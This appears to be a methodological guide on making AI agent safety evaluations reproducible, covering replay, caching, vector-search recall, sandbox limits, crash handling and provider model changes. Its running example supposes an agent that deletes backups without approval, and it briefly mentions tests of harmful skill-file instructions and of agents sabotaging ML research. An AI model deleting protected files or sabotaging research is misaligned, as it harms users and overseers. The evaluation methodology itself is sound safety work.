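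Evaluators who replay a trajectory should check that the software uses recorded tool results as well as recorded model responses. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes an early version of its agent-run recorder that returned saved model responses but sent tool calls to the live environment. During one replay, it tried to open a real connection to the recorded server. Replaying a deletion this way could delete the files again. A later *NovaFabric* paper (2026) describes a version that also returns recorded tool results and, by default, stops if a call has no recording or a recording goes unused. Destructive runs are still safer to replay in a disposable sandbox.

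### What to cache, clear and log

| Cache | When to use it | What to clear between runs | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV or prefix cache | For estimating rates; turn it off for exact replay unless the kernels cover cached prefixes | On one's own server, restart before each full pass, or reset before each scenario if order must not matter; OpenAI's cache can't be cleared | Setting, server version, weight format, scenario order, cached tokens per request |
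| Saved model responses | For testing a judge or resuming an interrupted evaluation; never for new repeats | All saved responses, or bypass the cache | Key, lifetime, hit or miss, response ID, number of fresh runs |
| Semantic cache | Only if the deployed product has one | All entries before each pass | Threshold, scenario order, and the earlier prompt behind each hit |
| Recorded tool results | For read-only sources and exact replay | Invented results and anything the agent changed; keep the original recordings | Recording date, missing calls, and whether each result was recorded, live or invented |

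## Fixing what the agent retrieves

An agent that searches a company's documents words its queries differently from run to run. Recorded results often won't include the query it makes, so evaluators usually need a working search engine. In the disk scenario, the rule "never delete backups without approval" might appear in one document among 100,000, and the agent will see it only if the search returns that document.

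### From text to a list of documents

Document search, like a semantic cache, compares vectors. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, usually of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and is trained so that texts with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The search software computes the document vectors in advance. For each query, it computes another vector and compares it with the document vectors, often using a dot product, which multiplies corresponding numbers and adds the results.

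Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the query "May I remove old backups?" becomes (0.6, 0.8).

- The backup policy is (0.8, 0.6), so its score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.
- A guide to cleaning disks is (0, 1) and scores 0.80.
- The holiday policy is (1, 0) and scores 0.60.

Exact search computes this score for every document and returns the k documents that score highest. It needs only a flat index, which *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) describes as the vectors stored one after another. Search time grows with the number of documents, so large systems use approximate indexes that compare the query with only some of them.

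The most widely used approximate index is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph with several layers. The bottom layer contains every document, and each higher layer contains a smaller random selection. Links connect each document to others with similar vectors. *DARTH* (Chatzakis, Papakonstantinou and Palpanas, 2026) describes how a search proceeds.

1. The search starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer. It moves to the neighbour closest to the query and repeats this until no neighbour is closer.
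2. It goes down one layer and continues from the same document, until it reaches the bottom.
3. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best documents so far. A setting called efSearch fixes the length of the list. The search looks at the neighbours of the closest unexplored document and adds any that beat the worst entry on the list.
4. It stops when the closest unexplored document is farther from the query than everything on the list, and returns the best k.

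Suppose efSearch is 2, and the search reaches a document in the bottom layer whose three neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 from the query. The backup policy is at 0.2 but is linked only to the neighbour at 0.7. The list keeps the documents at 0.5 and 0.6. If neither leads anywhere closer, the search stops without exploring the third neighbour and misses the policy. With efSearch at 3, the search would have found the policy.

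Two more settings apply when the software builds the graph. M limits the number of links per document, and efConstruction is the number of candidates the software considers when choosing those links. With higher values of all three settings, the software generally finds more of the right documents but uses more time or memory. Two systems left at their defaults can still have different settings. Elliott and Clark (2024), in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, collected the defaults of 14 systems and found an efSearch of 10 in HNSWLib, 16 in Meta's FAISS library, 40 in pgvector and 128 in Qdrant.

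An inverted file index (IVF) divides the vectors into clusters. It usually finds them with k-means, which starts from random centres and repeatedly moves each centre to the average of the vectors nearest to it. A search compares the query with every centre, picks the closest few, and compares the query with every document in those clusters. A setting called nprobe controls how many clusters it picks. With 100,000 documents in 100 equal clusters and nprobe at 5, the search makes 100 comparisons with centres and 5,000 with documents. If the policy is just over the border in a sixth cluster, the search misses it.

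The usual measure of such misses is recall@k, the share of the true k closest documents that the approximate search returns. If exact search returns documents 3, 8, 12, 20 and 41, and the approximate search returns 3, 8, 12, 41 and 57, recall@5 is 4/5, or 0.8. Recall doesn't measure whether the missing document mattered. If document 20 is the backup policy, the agent never sees the rule. Recall also measures only agreement with exact search. If the embedding model ranks the policy sixth, an agent that reads five documents will miss it even at a recall of 1.

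### A frozen index repeats its mistakes

The search in the HNSW example involves no random choice. If evaluators save the finished index and send it the same query vector again, a single-threaded search follows the same path and misses the policy again. If they run that query 50 times, the agent lacks the rule in every run, so the error is bias rather than noise. The results can vary only if there is a change in the index, the vectors, or the way the software divides the search among threads.

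Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested this with a framework called ReproRAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents found by a search. Their standard set-up used 100,000 documents and 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions and web passages. To isolate the index, they saved the document vectors, built each type of FAISS index five times from the same random seed, and sent the same queries to every build. Every index type, including HNSW and IVF, returned the same documents in the same order all five times. The results also stayed the same when the search ran on a GPU, and when four machines each held part of the collection.

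Wang and Tallent conclude that approximate search is not a main source of randomness between runs. Sato (2026) disagrees in *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization*. He lists construction order, thread count and hardware as causes of varying results, and calls the variation a liability for safety auditing. The two positions can be reconciled because Wang and Tallent held the seeds, thread counts and documents constant. Their experiment shows that evaluators can make approximate search repeatable. Production search engines often run without these controls, and their users have documented the effects.

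### Rebuilding and insertion order

Lucene is the open-source search library inside Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and Solr. *Non-deterministic results from KnnVectorQuery* reports that Lucene's nightly tests failed for about a week and a half because the same queries gave slightly different results each night, although the index was built in the same way. In two of the four queries quoted in the error message, the top result had changed. The code that assigned documents to layers took its random seed from the computer's clock. Version 9.1 fixed the problem.

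Fixing that seed did not make all later builds identical. Lin used Lucene 9.9.1 with 16 threads to build five HNSW indexes for each of 12 collections with more than 170,000 documents. He scored the results with nDCG@10, which rates the ranking of the first ten results from 0 to 1. On four collections, every build matched exact search to three decimal places. On BioASQ, a biomedical collection with 15 million documents, exact search scored 0.415 and the five builds scored 0.011 to 0.020 lower. Lin warns that an "unlucky" index could make one embedding model look worse than another. Such an index could also make one agent look worse than another if each has its own index.

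The order in which documents enter the graph can matter more, since each new document forms its links among those already there. Elliott and Clark indexed an online shop's fashion catalogue one product category at a time and varied the order of the five categories. For one embedding model, average recall ranged from 44% to 51% with efSearch at 10, and from 74% to 80% with efSearch at 40. On standard text collections, orders they designed to help or harm the graph changed recall by up to 12.8 points. For a homewares shop, the orders they tried changed recall by only about two points. A company that loads its security policies before its product manuals could therefore get a noticeably different index from one that loads the manuals first, especially if efSearch is low.

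A user of the Manticore search engine may have seen this effect. In *Getting different results for KNN query on replication nodes*, the user reports that servers holding the same rows gave different results after a program had inserted the rows in batches, but gave the same results after a single bulk import. The user couldn't reproduce the original difference, so the cause remains a guess.

### Updates, segments and copies

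Adding documents changes the results even when the index works perfectly. Wang and Tallent indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents and reran the queries. On average, 80% of the original top 50 documents were still in the top 50, with a range of 64% to 92% for HNSW. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they were a random sample, they should have taken about 20% of the top 50 places even under exact search. The documents that stayed kept their order, as they should, because their vectors hadn't changed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a changed collection and gives little evidence about errors in the index.

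To separate the two, evaluators have to compare the updated index with exact search on the updated collection. Loh and Lee (2026) made this comparison on a collection of images in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*. They tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99, then replaced a tenth of the data five times without retuning. The share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for an IVF index and from 11.1% to 16.7% for an HNSW one. An agent that writes to its own searchable memory also updates an index during the test, so a run can start with both the contents and the graph left by earlier runs.

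Results can vary even without any updates. Lucene divides an index into segments and builds a separate HNSW graph for each. Elastic's *Speeding up multi-graph vector search* explains that sharing information among the segment searches makes the whole search faster. But if threads search the segments at the same time, one thread's early success can make another stop sooner, so the results depend on which thread got ahead.

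This probably explains a problem that a user demonstrated on Elastic's forum, in *Recurring searches with the same request for dense_vector exhibit consistency issues*. The user stored 10,000 random vectors in an index with no copies, stopped writing to it, and sent each of 100 queries 100 times. Some queries gave inconsistent results in Elasticsearch 8.13.4, 8.15.1 and 8.17.0, but none did in 8.7.0. Merging the index into one segment made the results stable. Random vectors tend to lie at almost equal distances from a query, so the test probably exaggerates how often this happens with real documents.

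Many search services also keep several copies of an index, called replicas, and send each query to whichever is free. A reply in *There is a phenomenon in which the results change* explains that each Elasticsearch replica builds its own graph, so two replicas with the same documents can return different results. The suggested remedy is the `preference` setting, which sends a user's queries to the same copy. An Amazon OpenSearch user reports in *Inconsistent k-NN result counts between primary and replica shards* that even the number of results depended on the copy. A user with about 17 million vectors in another database, Weaviate, reports in *Non deterministic vector search return* that 10 to 15 of 1,000 results differed between two identical queries. These individual reports show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

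### Changing the vectors

Replacing the embedding model can change the results far more than rebuilding the index. Wang and Tallent compared three models using exact search on 5,000 documents, so the index introduced no error. For the average query, two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents and ranked the shared ones quite differently. If the same agent is evaluated twice with different embedding models, it is in effect tested with different documents.

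Changing only the number format had a much smaller effect. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical vectors for each model. Switching from 32-bit numbers to FP16 moved the BGE model's vectors by about 0.0006, and switching to BF16 moved them by 0.006. Wang and Tallent measured the vectors here, so these distances don't show how many retrieved documents would change. A document near the cut-off could still drop off the list.

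### The queries that an average hides

An index with high average recall can still have low recall on some queries. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (Zhang and Miller, 2025) searched 8.8 million MS MARCO vectors for the 1,000 closest documents to each of about 6,900 queries. With efSearch at 2,000, average recall was 0.97, but about 1,000 queries, or one in seven, had recall below 0.9. Raising efSearch for every query wastes time on the easy ones, so the paper's method estimates a suitable value for each query during the search.

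Loh and Lee found the same pattern when average recall was higher. They tuned three types of index to an average of 0.99 and asked for ten results per query, but between 5.8% and 7.3% of queries missed at least one of the true top ten. They also cite an earlier measurement of DiskANN, another graph index, in which average recall@10 was 0.9 but 4.8% of queries found none of the true top ten.

The failures became much more common when the real queries differed from those used for tuning. Developers without a log of real queries often tune an index using some of its own documents as queries. Loh and Lee did this for three collections, then sent real queries, either text descriptions of images or questions from users. When they asked for 100 results, between 51.4% and 99.6% of queries had recall below 0.99. Tuning on real queries reduced this share to between 4.5% and 18.7% when the index could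 reach the target average. An agent's searches are often questions, while the documents are mostly statements, so evaluators should measure recall on queries from the agent's own trajectories.

Loh and Lee propose a search method, PQR-Search, with a guarantee for every query:

P(recall(q) < τ) ≤ δ

Here q is the query, τ is the target recall and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The method rotates all the vectors randomly and stores a short code for each, with one bit per number in the vector. For a query, it first computes exact distances to some promising documents, which gives a provisional cut-off for the top k. It then uses the codes to rule out documents that almost certainly lie beyond the cut-off, and computes exact distances for the rest. Because the rotation is random, the chance of wrongly ruling out a document can be calculated for any set of documents and queries. In tests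 on 20 datasets, the guarantee failed 45 times in 4,176,000 trials. A single query took about 2.5 times as long as with an HNSW index tuned to an average recall of 0.99.

The probability in this guarantee is over the choice of rotation, not over repeated searches, so a query that fails under one rotation may keep failing until the index gets a new rotation. The guarantee limits how often the bias occurs, but repeating a search on the same index won't reveal it.

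### Six searches in one run

Suppose an agent runs six searches, each for a particular policy document, and each search has a 95% chance of returning its document. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the agent misses at least one document in 26% of runs (1 − 0.95⁶).

A miss rate like that could explain a gap as large as the one between the two teams' deletion rates. Suppose the agent deletes files in 4% of runs when it has all six documents and in 15% when one is missing. A team with exact search would measure 4%. A team with the approximate index would measure 0.74 × 4% + 0.26 × 15% = 6.9%.

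A frozen index breaks the independence assumption. If the agent sends the same queries in every run of a scenario, each query either always succeeds or always fails. Even if failures are independent across queries, the 26% is then a share of scenarios instead of runs. Of 200 scenarios, about 53 would lack a document in every run and the other 147 would never lack one. A team that repeated one of those 53 scenarios fifty times would see a miss every time and might mistake this for the agent's settled behaviour.

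Searches within a run may also fail together. If all six queries lead to the same poorly connected part of the graph, the agent may miss everything in 5% of cases and nothing in the others. If no two failures coincide, it misses a document in 30% of cases. The 95% figure alone is therefore consistent with any miss rate from 5% to 30%. An agent that rewords its queries at temperature 1 restores some variation, but the rewordings have similar vectors and may all miss the same document.

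### How much a missing document matters

Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, argues that recall exaggerates the harm, because the documents that replace the missing ones are often nearly as close to the query. He prefers to compare distances:

1/Ratio@k = k / Σᵢ (d̃ᵢ / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance to the i-th true neighbour and d̃ᵢ is the distance to the i-th document the search returned. If the true distances are 0.50 and 0.51 and the search returns documents at 0.50 and 0.52, recall@2 is 0.5, but the inverse ratio is 0.99.

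He tested the effect on answers with five sets of questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered each question from ten passages. He replaced up to six of these passages with the next closest ones, which lowered recall from 1.0 to as low as 0.4. On the three sets with human-written reference answers, a language model's grades for the answers changed by less than 1%. A measure of similarity in meaning was noisier and varied by up to 5.1%. On the other two sets, the grades fell by 1.5% or less.

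This is good evidence that ordinary question answering tolerates low recall, but the test conditions were favourable. The replacements were the best available, while a graph search that ends in the wrong region can return much worse ones. Several passages often answer a general question, but a company may state its backup rule only once. The closest substitute might be last year's version of the policy, which allowed the deletion. Its vector would be almost the same, as with the near-identical prompts that semantic caches fail to distinguish. Average grades can also hide rare failures. If 2 of 200 answers went from perfect to worthless, the average would fall by only 1%.

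Dimitropoulos also summarizes a contrary finding by a different Wang and colleagues. In their case study of a RAG system, search systems with similar average recall led to noticeably different answer quality. They attribute such differences to a minority of hard queries on which one system does much worse.

Loh and Lee accept that missing a few neighbours does little harm in RAG, where the results are interchangeable, but argue that each missed document can do serious harm in legal document review. Missed results also affect tasks that count or combine results. When they listed the five most common tags among the results of each query, indexes with an average recall of 0.99 gave a different list from exact search for up to 27% of queries. An agent that asks which folders any policy protects has such a task, because it needs the complete set.

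None of these studies counted unsafe actions. The effect on a safety evaluation probably depends on how many scenarios have an outcome that a single document can change. Evaluators can measure this directly by running the same scenarios with exact search.

### Exact search, snapshots and logs

Lin sees no compelling advantage in HNSW for collections of fewer than a million documents. The table gives the queries per second he measured on a 2022 desktop computer, using 16 threads and precomputed query vectors.

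| Collection | Documents | Exact search | HNSW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA-2018 | 57,638 | 290 | 330 |
| Robust04 | 528,155 | 57 | 150 |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 15 | 140 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 7.6 | 74 |
| BioASQ | 14,914,603 | 2.6 | 56 |

An evaluation needs far fewer searches than a public service. For example, 200 scenarios with 50 runs each and six searches per run require 60,000 searches. At the speeds in the table, exact search would complete them in about 18 minutes over half a million documents and in a little over six hours over 15 million. The agent itself often takes much longer to run.

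Exact search alone may not make retrieval reproducible. In *Reindexing Produces Different Result On The Same Query Vector*, a user named Sinha reports that results sometimes changed after reindexing even with brute-force search, though less often than with the approximate index. Documents with equal scores can swap places, for instance, so the software should break ties by a fixed rule, such as putting the lowest identifier first. The index should also store uncompressed vectors, because Lin found that Lucene's 8-bit compression is not deterministic and lowered nDCG@10 by up to 0.012 even in a flat index.

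If the deployed agent uses an approximate index, switching to exact search changes the system under test. In that case, evaluators should estimate the unsafe-action rate with the deployed index and use exact search as a comparison.

1. Save the documents and their vectors, with the version and number format of the embedding model. If the model changes, recompute every vector, because vectors from two models are not comparable.
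2. For a small collection, use exact search if the product does too or if the evaluators are free to choose. Otherwise, save the finished index files. A script that rebuilds the index is not enough, since the new graph may differ.
3. Record the library version and all the search settings. Apache Lucene's *Migration Guide* describes how version 10.5 changed the way one type of vector search moves through the graph, so the same files can give different results after an upgrade.
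4. Send every query to one copy of the index. For exact replay, merge its segments or switch off parallel search within a query.
5. Make the index read-only, or restore it before each run if the agent can write to it.
6. For every search, log the query text and vector, the identifiers of the returned documents, their order and scores, and a hash of each text. An identifier alone won't reveal that somebody has edited the document.
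7. After the runs, repeat all the logged queries with exact search on the same vectors and compare the lists.

The comparison in step 7 helps explain individual deletions. If exact search finds the backup policy and the deployed index doesn't, the index caused the miss, and a higher efSearch or nprobe may fix it. If both miss the policy, the cause is the embedding model or the wording of the query. If the agent received the policy and deleted the backups anyway, better retrieval would not have helped.

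To measure the effect on the deletion rate, the team should then rerun the scenarios with exact search in place of the deployed index and everything else unchanged. Swapping the documents in an old trajectory isn't enough, because an agent that reads the policy in its second turn may run different searches afterwards.

A snapshot makes the result reproducible for one build of the index. If the company rebuilds its index every night, the rate measured on Tuesday's build may not hold for Wednesday's. The team can build several indexes with different seeds and insertion orders, divide the runs of each scenario among them, and report the rate for each build as well as the average.

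## Controlling the sandbox and the tools

An agent's commands need memory, processor time and often a network connection. If the sandbox runs short of any of these, a command can fail or the whole run can end early. When a run ends early, the evaluators still have to label it.

Most agent sandboxes are containers. A container is a group of processes that share the host machine's operating system but can access only their own files and have their own resource limits. It starts from an image, a saved copy of those files, including the installed programs.

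Many teams manage their containers with Kubernetes. Its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* describes two memory settings. The request is the amount Kubernetes reserves for the container, and the limit is the amount above which the operating system may kill it. In one Kubernetes example, a container with a request of 50 mebibytes and a limit of 100 is killed when it tries to take 250. The container can use between 50 and 100 mebibytes if the host machine has memory to spare. If the host runs short, Kubernetes will probably remove a container that has exceeded its request, so a run's survival can depend on the other runs on the same machine.

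Exceeding the memory limit doesn't always end the run. The system typically stops one process. If that process is the agent's command, the agent sees a failure and tries something else. If it is the container's main process, Kubernetes may restart the container. A restart normally restores the original files, so a judge that inspects the disk afterwards could find backups that the agent had deleted. Processor limits only slow a container down, which matters if the run also has a time limit.

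### Anthropic's experiment

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much these settings can change a score. Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processor power, which Anthropic had set as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a run. The leaderboard's sandbox provider allowed such spikes.

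Anthropic then tested one Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six resource settings ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01).

Success rose mostly after resources exceeded three times the recommended level. At three times, errors had already fallen to 2.1%, but the change in success was within the noise (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed runs weren't heading for a correct solution anyway. Removing the limits entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4 points, so the extra resources must also have helped runs that would not have crashed. On one task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries, which works only with plenty of memory, while others write the mathematics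 themselves and need much less.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks that use less memory. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but didn't measure this effect.

Anthropic recommends setting the request and the limit separately. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb spikes, but narrow enough that scores at the request and at the limit differ only by noise. Terminal-Bench used the same method for version 4.0. The maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs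 that exceed the token limit.

A safety evaluation needs its own calibration. Anthropic's scores varied by just under 2 points between the recommended resources and three times that amount. That variation may be tolerable on a coding test, but if a safety evaluation measures a 4% deletion rate, 2 points is half of the measured rate.

### How crashes distort a safety score

These experiments counted completed tasks, so any implication for safety scores is an inference. A crashed run usually counts as a failure on a coding test and lowers the score. On a safety test, though, crashes can make an agent look safer than it is, because a judge that checks for deleted files will label a run safe if it crashes before the agent deletes any.

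The reported deletion rate depends on how the team treats crashed runs. Suppose 12 of the 200 runs crash, and the agent deletes files in 4% of the other 188, or about 7.5 runs. If a quarter of the crashed runs (3) would have ended in a deletion, the rate without crashes would have been about 5.3%.

| Treatment of the 12 crashed runs | Reported deletion rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 3.8% |
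| Leave them out | 4.0% |
| Count them as unsafe | 9.8% |

Leaving out the crashed runs gives the right answer only if they would have gone like the others. The figure of a quarter is an assumption, but crashed runs may well be unusual. An agent that runs out of memory while compressing the backups is already working on the files at risk. It may also be more careful than one that deletes the backups at once, so the result could be too high or too low.

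Published evaluations differ in how they count unresolved cases and failed runs. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), which tests whether harmful instructions in an agent's skill files lead to dangerous operations, divides the confirmed cases by all 108 cases, so a case the judge can't resolve lowers the rate just as a safe one does. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, stops the whole evaluation at the first error by default (*Handling Errors*). If a team sets it to tolerate errors, failed runs get no score and are left out of the rate.

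*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach in a test of everyday tasks. Runs that left no files failed all their criteria, including the safety ones. Agents using the Claude Code scaffold failed a safety criterion 3.0 points more often than those using Codex, but the gap was only 0.5 points among runs that left files. Koc and colleagues don't explain why the files were missing. They also identified these runs by their failure on every criterion, so removing them was almost bound to lower the failure rates.

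A missing label can also go unnoticed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a test of airline customer service in which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways, which happened in 51% of the general-purpose agent's runs and 98% of the specialised agent's. The software stored the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded them, the gap disappeared. The same fault would make an agent look safer in a count of deletions, because a missing label stored as zero would be counted as "no deletion". Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored.

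### Time limits and slow responses

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had hit the time limit. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Claude Code. Extending the limits to as much as 32 times their original length closed a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4, so most of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. In a safety test, a short limit could make a slow agent look safer because the agent has less time to reach the unsafe act.

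A slow API can have the same effect. Suppose a run is limited to ten minutes, the commands take 7.5 seconds per turn, and the agent would delete the backups on turn 18. If the model takes 20 seconds to respond each turn, turn 18 ends after 495 seconds and the judge sees the deletion. If it takes 30 seconds, the run stops after turn 16 and the judge labels it safe.

Inspect's *Setting Limits* describes a "working limit", which excludes time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a failed request. It wouldn't help in this example, because a slow request that succeeds still counts as work. A limit on the number of turns would help, since it doesn't depend on speed. The team can add a generous clock limit to stop runs that hang.

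Retrying a failed model request is usually harmless because the agent hasn't yet acted on the response. Retrying a tool call is riskier because the tool may have run before the connection dropped. A second call could then send the same email again, for example. The evaluation software should check the state of the sandbox before it repeats a call that changes anything.

### Websites and packages that change

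An image fixes the files at the start of a run, but not what the agent downloads later. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In nine of them, a package, website or other outside dependency had changed, although the images had not. Buchanan and colleagues put the number of tasks affected by outside changes at 12. Eight of the repaired tasks had too few resources for a valid solution to finish reliably.

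They detect such changes by rerunning a known correct solution, because the cheaper AI models they tried as reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had changed. A broken environment can also raise the score. In one task, a faulty build left the checker without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

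Safety evaluators could adapt this check by writing two scripts for each scenario, one that completes the task safely and one that performs the unsafe act. The judge should label the first safe and the second unsafe. Running both scripts before and after each batch of runs would reveal many changes in the environment and some faults in the judge.

The team can prevent changes by installing the packages in the image, blocking other downloads, and replacing websites with recorded pages. If a scenario needs a live website, the team should log every response and, as with server load, alternate between the agents it is comparing.

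### Which runs are invalid

The team should write its rules for invalid runs before the test and apply them without looking at the safety labels. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses rules of this kind, counting a run as valid if it ended normally and the evaluator could process the result, whether or not the answer was correct.

The cause of a failure also matters in deciding whether to score a run. *InfraBench* repeats a run without scoring it if the environment fails to start. After the agent begins, timeouts and any damage the agent causes count towards its score, so it can't earn another attempt by breaking its environment. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise replaces runs that ended without a valid result because of an API or infrastructure failure, but it scores a run if the agent itself used up the memory or time.

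That last rule needs a condition for safety evaluations. If users' machines have the same limit, the crash is part of the agent's normal behaviour. If the evaluators set a tighter limit than users have, the crash may have prevented an unsafe act that would happen in real use.

| How the run ended | What to do |
|---|---|
| The sandbox or scaffold failed to start | Replace the run |
| The API or the host machine failed | Replace the run, whatever the agent had done so far |
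| The agent reached a limit that users also have | Keep the run and judge the actions and the state it left |
| The agent reached a limit tighter than users have | Raise the limit and repeat all runs of that scenario, including those that finished |
| The agent broke its own sandbox | Keep the run and judge it from logs stored outside the sandbox |
| The provider's safety filter stopped the model | Keep the run if users have the same filter, and report these cases separately |
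| The judge failed | Judge the stored trajectory again, without rerunning the agent |

The last row requires care when automatic retries are enabled. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* explains that if the judge causes an error, the framework's retry setting can rerun the whole scenario, including the agent's part.

### Replacing runs without selecting on the outcome

Trashchenkov (2026) warns in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that retrying an agent's own failures turns a test into a search for its best attempt. Inspect's documentation adds that even retries after errors can bias a score if some kinds of run cause errors more often than others. Suppose the agent compresses the backups in 50% of runs, asks the user in 40% and deletes them in 10%. If compression always crashes the container and the team retries until a run finishes, only the other two outcomes remain, and the deletion rate appears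 to be 20%.

Keeping the interrupted runs that were unsafe and replacing the rest also inflates the measured rate. Suppose the agent deletes files in 4% of complete runs, and API failures stop some runs after half of those deletions would have happened. Then 2% of the stopped runs contain a deletion. If the team keeps these and reruns the other 98%, the share with deletions in this group will be 2% + 98% × 4% = 5.9%. The team should replace every run that the API stopped and report any deletions in the discarded runs separately, because they did happen.

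The team should also set the maximum number of replacements in advance. If a run still fails after, say, two replacements, the team should record it as missing. Trashchenkov's software records the number of attempts and the reason for each failure, and reports scores with and without retries.

### Reporting the invalid share

The report should give the number of invalid runs for each agent and each cause, including runs that the team replaced. If any runs are still missing, it should also give the range of possible rates, as it would for runs that leave a recording. This range is always as wide as the share of runs that are missing (6 points for the 12 crashed runs), so even a few missing runs can matter near a threshold. If two of the runs that the first deletion team labelled safe had crashed instead, the agent's highest possible rate would be 5%, and it would no longer clearly meet the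 "release below 5%" rule.

Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of runs from their failure analysis because of infrastructure errors. If a safety test lost 27% of its 200 runs this way and the agent deleted files in 4% of the rest, the true rate across all 200 runs could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Such a test needs better infrastructure before it can support a conclusion about safety.

Averaging repeated runs can hide missing verdicts. If one run of a scenario has a score and another has no verdict, Inspect's default average uses only the scored run and does not report the scenario as unscored. The team should therefore count the runs without verdicts before averaging.

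Runs that finish without reaching the risky moment need a separate count. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android apps, excludes runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach the planted attack, so that inability isn't counted as safety. If the agent never found the backups in 40 of 200 runs and deleted them in 8 of the others, it deleted files in 4% of all runs but in 5% of those in which it found them. The first figure estimates how often users would lose files in these scenarios. The second is better for comparing agents of different ability, though the remaining runs may cover different scenarios for each agent.

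## Detecting changes made by the model provider

A provider can change a hosted model in a way that alters the agent's behavior from one day to the next, while every request still succeeds and every response carries the same model name. If this happened between the two teams' tests, it could explain the gap between 4% and 7%, and the trajectories alone might not reveal it.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

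- The weights can change. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The company listed the switch in its changelog, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected it from the model's answers alone.
- The number format can change. *HindsightBench* (2026) tested how much a model's knowledge of later events affects its decisions about the past. With the same Qwen3.6-27B weights, the effect was 19.3 percentage points in an 8-bit format and 5.6 in BF16, while a 4-bit version agreed with the 8-bit one. The intervals around 19.3 and 5.6 overlap slightly, so chance may explain part of the drop.
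- Providers replace hardware and serving software. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster in February 2026 with unchanged weights. Since July 30, 2026, requests marked "priority" have gone to a newer Fast mode without any change on the user's side.
- The code that prepares inputs can change. OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images three days after releasing them, and advised users who send images to rerun their evaluations.
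- A router can send the same request to different servers, and a product can change its default settings or system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every conversation).
- Safety filters can block a request or pass it to another model.

Some filters have been invisible to users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's system card described safeguards to limit its help with developing frontier AI models. According to Willison (2026), who quotes the card, the company could weaken the model's answers without users seeing it, by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or adding a small trained component to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but an evaluation of whether agents sabotage machine-learning research could consist largely of the kind of request they target. After complaints,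 the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

### What version pins and fingerprints promise

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed for as long as the ID exists. From the 4.6 generation onwards, this includes names without a date, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is one fixed version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version. The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently.

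Model names used inside products are less strictly tied to a single model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the alias `fable` normally refers to Fable 5.1, but it refers to Fable 5 in sessions that pass through a Claude apps gateway. Older versions of Claude Code resolve some aliases to older models. OpenAI intends the model behind `chat-latest` to change, and its changelog lists at least six versions between May and November 2026.

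A pinned model version is also available only until the provider retires it. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down o3-deep-research, including its dated version, on July 23, which gave teams three months to reproduce results on that model.

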